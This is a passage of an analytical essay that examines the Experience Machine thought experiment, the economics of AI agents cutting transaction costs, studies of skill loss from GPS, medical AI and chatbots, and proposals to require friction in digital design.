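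Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Weijers had not removed the machine's extra pleasure, which is a large difference because someone can value reality and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland asked people to explain their answers instead of offering a coin flip as an option, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

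This is good evidence for Frischmann and Selinger's guess about the coin. Status quo bias cannot easily explain the result, because Boris has no status quo to keep. A bet that one's present life is free cannot easily explain it either, because in the story half of Boris's life was not real. Most people instead told Rowland that reality matters in itself.

Weijers's two runs also cast some doubt on free will as the main reason. In the earlier run, students read that people on the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60 percent) chose the machine for Boris. In the later run, people on the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 54.5 percent chose it. The difference could easily be chance, and the two runs used different students, but one would expect a larger drop if people cared mainly about free will.

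Frischmann and Selinger do not rest their case on surveys, arguing that psychology can help to improve a thought experiment but cannot answer the moral question it raises. They also quote and reject the philosopher Joseph Mendola's complaint that the machine relies on "unfamiliar gadgetry", because such technology is no longer very unfamiliar. Both replies are reasonable, but the surveys do matter to the claim that most people would refuse to flip the coin, because that claim is about what people would do.

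### Should anyone build it for everyone?

In Nozick's thought experiment, people choose for themselves whether to plug in, and anyone who refuses still has a world outside the machine. Frischmann and Selinger remove the plug, as in the essay, but now ask readers to imagine having the authority to build the Experience Machine n.0 for all of humanity. They admit that the greatest possible happiness for everyone "sounds pretty darn good".

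Frischmann and Selinger still think the most efficient method would be to lower people's expectations, but they now object to the system determining which kind of people to produce. This is a better argument than the essay's, because it holds even if they are wrong about efficiency. Cultivated tastes might yield enough pleasure to justify the resources they require, in which case the system would fill the world with "happy sages".

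Frischmann and Selinger expect few people to build the machine, since doing so would amount to plugging in everyone else, and they think even a committed hedonist would hesitate. The coin flip gives this expectation little support, because it shows that people prefer reality when happiness is equal, whereas the Experience Machine n.0 offers far more happiness. About half of Weijers's students chose the machine when it was much more enjoyable. But they were judging what was best for one man, and might answer differently if asked to impose the machine on everybody.

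Frischmann and Selinger put the question to the philosopher Peter Singer, who disagreed with their conclusion. He replied that democracy is "a means to an end rather than an end in itself", and that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more. His condition is harder to meet than theirs, because their machine serves only humans and they do not discuss the suffering of other species. A world of contented people who kept animals in misery would not satisfy him.

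Their answer is pluralism. People have different, defensible ideas of a good life, and they should have room to pursue them. This requires the freedom to be off and freedom from engineered determinism. Frischmann and Selinger compare a machine that nobody can leave to an authoritarian government imposing a state religion.

Part of this defense would not persuade Singer. Frischmann and Selinger say that letting people choose their own ends has proved the best way for different people to live together and learn from experience how to live well. Singer could agree and add that the machine would do better, since it could shape people's tastes until they no longer disagreed. To answer this, pluralists must hold that choosing one's own ends is valuable even when it makes people less happy. Frischmann and Selinger hold this, but someone who thinks only happiness matters will not accept it as a premise.

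In a note, Frischmann and Selinger concede that if the only alternatives were the machine and the world exactly as it is, the choice might be very difficult, because the machine would give billions of people longer and happier lives. They reply that people can build much better worlds than either, so the strength of their case depends on what those worlds would be like. Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed the book for the LSE, found its warnings about creeping data collection well supported but its call for a "new humanism" underdeveloped.

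In Scientific American, Frischmann moves from what people would choose to whether they will be asked at all. He expects that they will be offered neither a chance to plug in nor a vote. To economists who might say that consumers vote with their purchases, he replies that companies shape consumers' preferences with exaggerated claims and omissions, and that people gradually came to depend on services that seemed free. As an everyday example of what efficiency would remove, he gives the checkout line, where waiting can be a nuisance but also gives shoppers time to talk to someone or think better of a purchase.

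### Where the resistance comes from

Frischmann and Selinger concede that today's objectors also owe their values to their surroundings. They write that earlier generations engineered today's belief in free will as part of an inheritance of shared ideals. They also cite the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that the high value people place on accomplishment may be a collective self-deception left over from the unreflective habits of distant ancestors. They reply only that Crisp may have it backwards.

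Frischmann and Selinger say the concession neither undermines their question nor makes it easier to answer. But it does weaken the appeal to intuition. Ninety percent agreement in Rowland's survey could show that reality matters, or that the respondents had grown up learning that it does.

Frischmann and Selinger argue that each generation benefits from what its ancestors passed down, and so has a duty to pass it on. But people also inherit prejudices and unjust institutions, and Frischmann and Selinger themselves use slavery to show that ideals can change for the better. The duty to pass on an inheritance doesn't determine which parts of it to keep.

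Frischmann and Selinger have a stronger reply in their emphasis on the abilities people need to ask what sort of people they want to be. People whose upbringing leaves these abilities intact can correct what it taught them, as happened when societies that raised people to accept slavery came to reject it. A world that settled everyone's beliefs and tastes would also shape what people want, but nobody in it could make such a correction.

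For the same reason, Frischmann and Selinger would still oppose the machine if most people voted to build it, which can look unfair because they count widespread refusal in their favor. They argue that respecting people's choices makes sense only if those people can choose freely, and that people who can choose freely should not take that ability away from their descendants. A majority vote to abolish all future elections raises the same problem.

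## The case for removing friction and the evidence on what is lost

Much friction does nothing to help people choose freely, and some of it takes choices away. Cass Sunstein calls this kind "sludge". In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), he reports that the United States government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015 and recommends simpler forms, reminders and automatic enrollment. He would keep some paperwork because it can prevent fraud or stop people from acting rashly.

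American students who want financial aid for college have to file a long form that repeats much of their family's tax return. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) arranged for a tax preparation company to help randomly chosen low-income families complete it. Over the next three years, 36 percent of the high school seniors in those families completed two years of college, compared with 28 percent of seniors whose families got no help. Students whose families received only an estimate of the aid they could get did no better than those whose families got nothing. The helper's encouragement may have mattered as well as the saved effort, but it is hard to believe that the form did these students any good.

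### What cheap agents could do

The broader economic case concerns AI agents, software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, observe that most transaction costs are the cost of human labor. If software can do the work for almost nothing, people will make deals that are now too much trouble.

An AI agent can make searching easier by asking dozens of plumbers for quotes at once. To save time, people settle early when they bargain, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power. It could start negotiating in January 2026 for a house to rent in summer 2027, and keep many such negotiations going. Agents could also choose better contracts. Many customers pick a phone plan that doesn't suit the way they use their phone, and companies profit from the mistake. If agents prevented such mistakes, companies would have more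 reason to compete on quality.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest change from market designs that are now impractical. One such design, deferred acceptance, could match workers with employers. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is tedious with thousands of jobs, but an agent could work out a ranking from a written description of what a person wants.

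One early product of this kind, OpenAI's Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported in December that the company had opened Dots to more subscribers. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they keep working while the user is away but ask for approval before sensitive actions.

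People have also long been suspicious of whatever makes buying easier. *The Friction Paradox* traces this suspicion through hostility to supermarkets, department stores and digital platforms, and argues that the critics would sacrifice low prices, convenience and innovation.

### The frictions that come back

Although Andrey Fradkin, one of its five authors, works for Amazon, *The Coasean Singularity* says that agents may leave everyone worse off even if each person is right to use one. Frischmann and Selinger's techno-social dilemma has the same structure, but they worry about the effects on people rather than on markets, which are the economists' concern.

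Job applications are the clearest case. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 10 employers have one job each. If applying takes an evening, each person might apply to one employer, and each employer reads about 10 applications. If agents apply everywhere, each employer receives 100 applications, but there are still only 10 jobs. Some employers may find a better candidate in the larger pile, but they can no longer judge who is interested by who made the effort to apply. Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally in *Levels of Friction* that people do vastly more of a thing when it becomes easy, so systems that relied on it being hard may break.

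Companies will also defend their profits. They may make prices harder for an agent to compare, for instance by bundling unrelated products. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Better matching could even raise prices, since a seller whose product suits someone perfectly can charge that person more.

How well a shopping agent serves customers depends largely on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent supplied by a shopping platform to rented bowling shoes. It works well on the platform, but customers can't use it elsewhere, and it may steer them toward whatever the platform wants to sell. An agent that customers bring themselves should serve them better, unless the platform restricts its access. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

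The economists also expect people to add some friction back deliberately. Social media sites might charge for each post to deter floods of automated posts, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents for visiting. So the economists do not defend the frictionless world of the Coase Theorem, and they disagree with Frischmann mostly about which frictions are worth having.

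### Is effort only a cost?

Shahidi and colleagues assume that people want agents only for the results, since hardly anyone enjoys compiling price lists for gas grills. That is surely true of grills, but John Horton, a coauthor, included a counterexample when he presented the paper at a workshop in September 2025. His slides mention a Kurt Vonnegut essay about buying envelopes and label it "transaction costs as consumption". Vonnegut liked to go out for a single envelope, although he could have ordered a hundred, because he enjoyed the people he met on the way.

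Suppose a woman needs something from a shop, and walking there and back takes half an hour. She values her time at $20 an hour, so the walk takes $10 worth of her time, but her enjoyment of it is worth $14 to her. Delivery costs $3 and takes no time. Walking leaves her $4 better off and delivery leaves her $3 worse off, so she should walk. A system that counts only time and money would compare $10 with $3 and order delivery. It would record a saving of $7, although she would be $7 worse off than if she had walked. On a rainy day, when her enjoyment of the walk is worth only $2, delivery would be better.

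Vonnegut's view is therefore compatible with economics. The practical problem is that a phone can record half an hour saved more easily than the pleasure of a walk. Horton predicts that people will want their agents to watch them and estimate how much they enjoy things. With those estimates, an agent might leave the walk in a person's day, but making them would require the kind of constant monitoring that Frischmann refused for his son.

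A harder difficulty is how the woman arrived at the $14. She knows she likes the walk because she has taken it. Horton's list of the tasks involved in using a market begins with "Forming preferences", and Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could help with this too. If a buyer keeps favoring houses near parks, for example, the agent might ask whether green space matters to them. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that people develop their own tastes and beliefs through the pauses and resistance that efficient design removes. Both claims could be true. An agent can help a person notice an existing taste, but an agent that has always ordered delivery has no record of walks from which to infer that the person likes them.

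People also react differently to the same obstacle. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, asked six designers to develop ideas with an AI tool that sometimes hid every second word, showed its answer slowly or replaced it with a cryptic metaphor. One designer found the metaphors liberating because she had to work out the answer herself. Another called the obstacles "just annoying". Because the sample was so small and everyone met the obstacles in the same order, the study cannot show how common either reaction is or whether the designers' ideas improved.

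A larger experiment could give a randomly chosen half of a group an agent to run their errands for a year. If they were at least as happy from day to day as the other half, and rarely took errands back when they could, effort would seem to be mostly a burden. If many of them paid to have some errands back, or felt worse without understanding why, the case for keeping friction would be much stronger. Peter Singer and the pluralists could not use the result to decide whether choosing for oneself matters apart from happiness.

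### Do people lose the abilities they hand over?

Satellite navigation is an obvious place to look for what is lost, since people have used it for years. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers about their lifetime use of GPS and tested how well they found their way through virtual environments without it. Heavier users did worse, but they might have been poor navigators to begin with, so Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. They had not turned to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that poor navigation explains their heavier use. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the study did not assign them to use GPS or go without it.

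The stakes are higher in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so this looks like the loss of a skill they already had. However, the study was not a randomized trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Even if the doctors did lose skill, this would harm patients only when the AI is off or wrong.

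Experiments with learners have given more mixed results. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in mathematics. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but scored 17 percent lower than them on an exam taken without the chatbot. A third group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answer. These students did better still in practice, and about as well as the book group on the exam. The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment couldn't measure how long the harm would last. It also tested a skill the students were still learning.

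In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had adults practice rewriting cover letters, some with an AI tool and some alone. Those who used the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters afterwards without it. Just seeing a good example from the AI helped about as much, so the tool may have worked by showing people what good writing looks like. Seeing the answer to an equation wouldn't help in the same way, because it doesn't show how to solve it.

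Handing over a task sometimes weakens the ability to do it, and the tool's design makes a large difference. This evidence supports the drawbacks of outsourcing listed in *Re-Engineering Humanity* better than the slide toward cheap bliss that the essay describes. Frischmann and Selinger care most about people's capacity to reflect and decide what they want, but none of these studies measured that. In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview with Speculative Friction, Frischmann suggests that students who write essays with chatbots may lose skills or fail to develop them, but he offers no data.

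To test the larger fear, a trial could let a randomly chosen group delegate most of their everyday choices to an agent for a year or two, then have all participants make unfamiliar decisions unaided. The results would strongly support Frischmann and Selinger if the delegators had become worse at weighing options, even in matters the agent had never handled, and stayed worse after practice. If they recovered within a week, that would suggest delegation had only left them out of practice, as people get with long division.

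### Who decides which friction stays?

Lost abilities matter less if people can stop using the system and recover them. Horton expects agents mostly to use existing markets with a few additions, much as driverless cars use ordinary roads. If so, people could still shop for themselves. He also considers markets that are built for machines and exclude people. Shahidi and colleagues add that platforms might one day refuse direct access and make customers go through an approved agent.

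For now, companies make most of these decisions. Frischmann and Benesch describe an iPhone menu on which a user could turn on location tracking with one tap. Turning it off took a tap, a warning and a second tap on red text. (Apple later added separate choices for each app.) Apple had removed friction only from the choice it preferred, which is close to sludge. In *Silicon Valley's Frictionless Future*, Kemper and Jankowski examine more than thirty years of material about Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook and conclude that the ideal of frictionless design serves the industry's interests.

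Frischmann and Benesch want governments to require friction where it serves a public purpose, as towns do with speed bumps. They call this friction-in-design regulation. They argue that many such rules could survive a free speech challenge under the US Constitution, because courts already accept reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on megaphones at night, provided that the limits don't depend on what people say.

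One proposed rule would require websites to show customers a contract's most important terms, and ask a question to check that they understood, before clicking "I agree" could bind them. Courts would refuse to enforce a contract without such evidence. In *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, Frischmann and Vardi (2025) go further and propose abolishing one-click contracts and requiring companies to obtain "demonstrably informed consent". The law professor Nancy Kim, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, points out that a duty to teach customers the terms would make it costly for companies to add terms simply because they can. The rule might therefore shorten contracts as well as slow people down.

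A software agent that can use a browser could probably answer the quiz question for the customer, who would then learn nothing. But an agent that reads every term and rejects the bad ones may protect the customer better than a quiz would. Frischmann himself suggests that a chatbot could translate legal language for users. An agent could get customers fair terms without helping them understand those terms, so lawmakers would have to decide whether they want fairness or understanding.

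Some evidence suggests that small obstacles can work at scale. After false rumors of child kidnapping led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp restricted forwarding. Eventually, once a message had been forwarded many times, users could pass it on to only one chat at a time. The company reported a 70 percent drop in the spread of such messages, a figure that includes true messages as well as false ones. In *Fact and Friction*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm and two colleagues found many ways around the restrictions.

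One objection is that such rules are paternalistic. This is a weak objection to the forwarding limit, which protects third parties from a mob, but a stronger one to a contract quiz, since an adult who prefers to click without reading may know what they are doing. Frischmann and Benesch could reply that the existing button already shapes people's behavior and that a short delay forbids nothing. Kocaballi and colleagues think people should be able to switch friction off, which would answer the objection. But the designer in their study who copied the AI's ideas word for word was also one of the two who rejected every obstacle, so optional friction may miss the people it is meant to help.

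Added friction also burdens some people more than others. Losing ten minutes a week matters more to a parent with two jobs than to a retired person. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge this problem, noting that the puzzles websites use to keep out bots can shut out people with poor sight entirely. Research on public benefits suggests that the effect can be large. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied closures of the American government offices that help people apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent, and the effect was largest among applicants with little education, low earnings or moderately severe conditions. A quiz is a much smaller obstacle than the loss of an office, but it may also screen out people who aren't careless.

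Regulators could test the quiz by requiring it for a random share of a service's new customers. The rule would be worthwhile if those customers later understood their contracts better and regretted fewer of them, and if people with little time or schooling did not give up more often than others. Researchers could more easily check whether people can still opt out, by regularly comparing how much money and time it takes to rent a home, find a job or book a doctor's appointment with and without an agent. The freedom to be off would still be real if the gap stayed small, but if it kept growing, only people with money and time to spare could refuse to use an agent.
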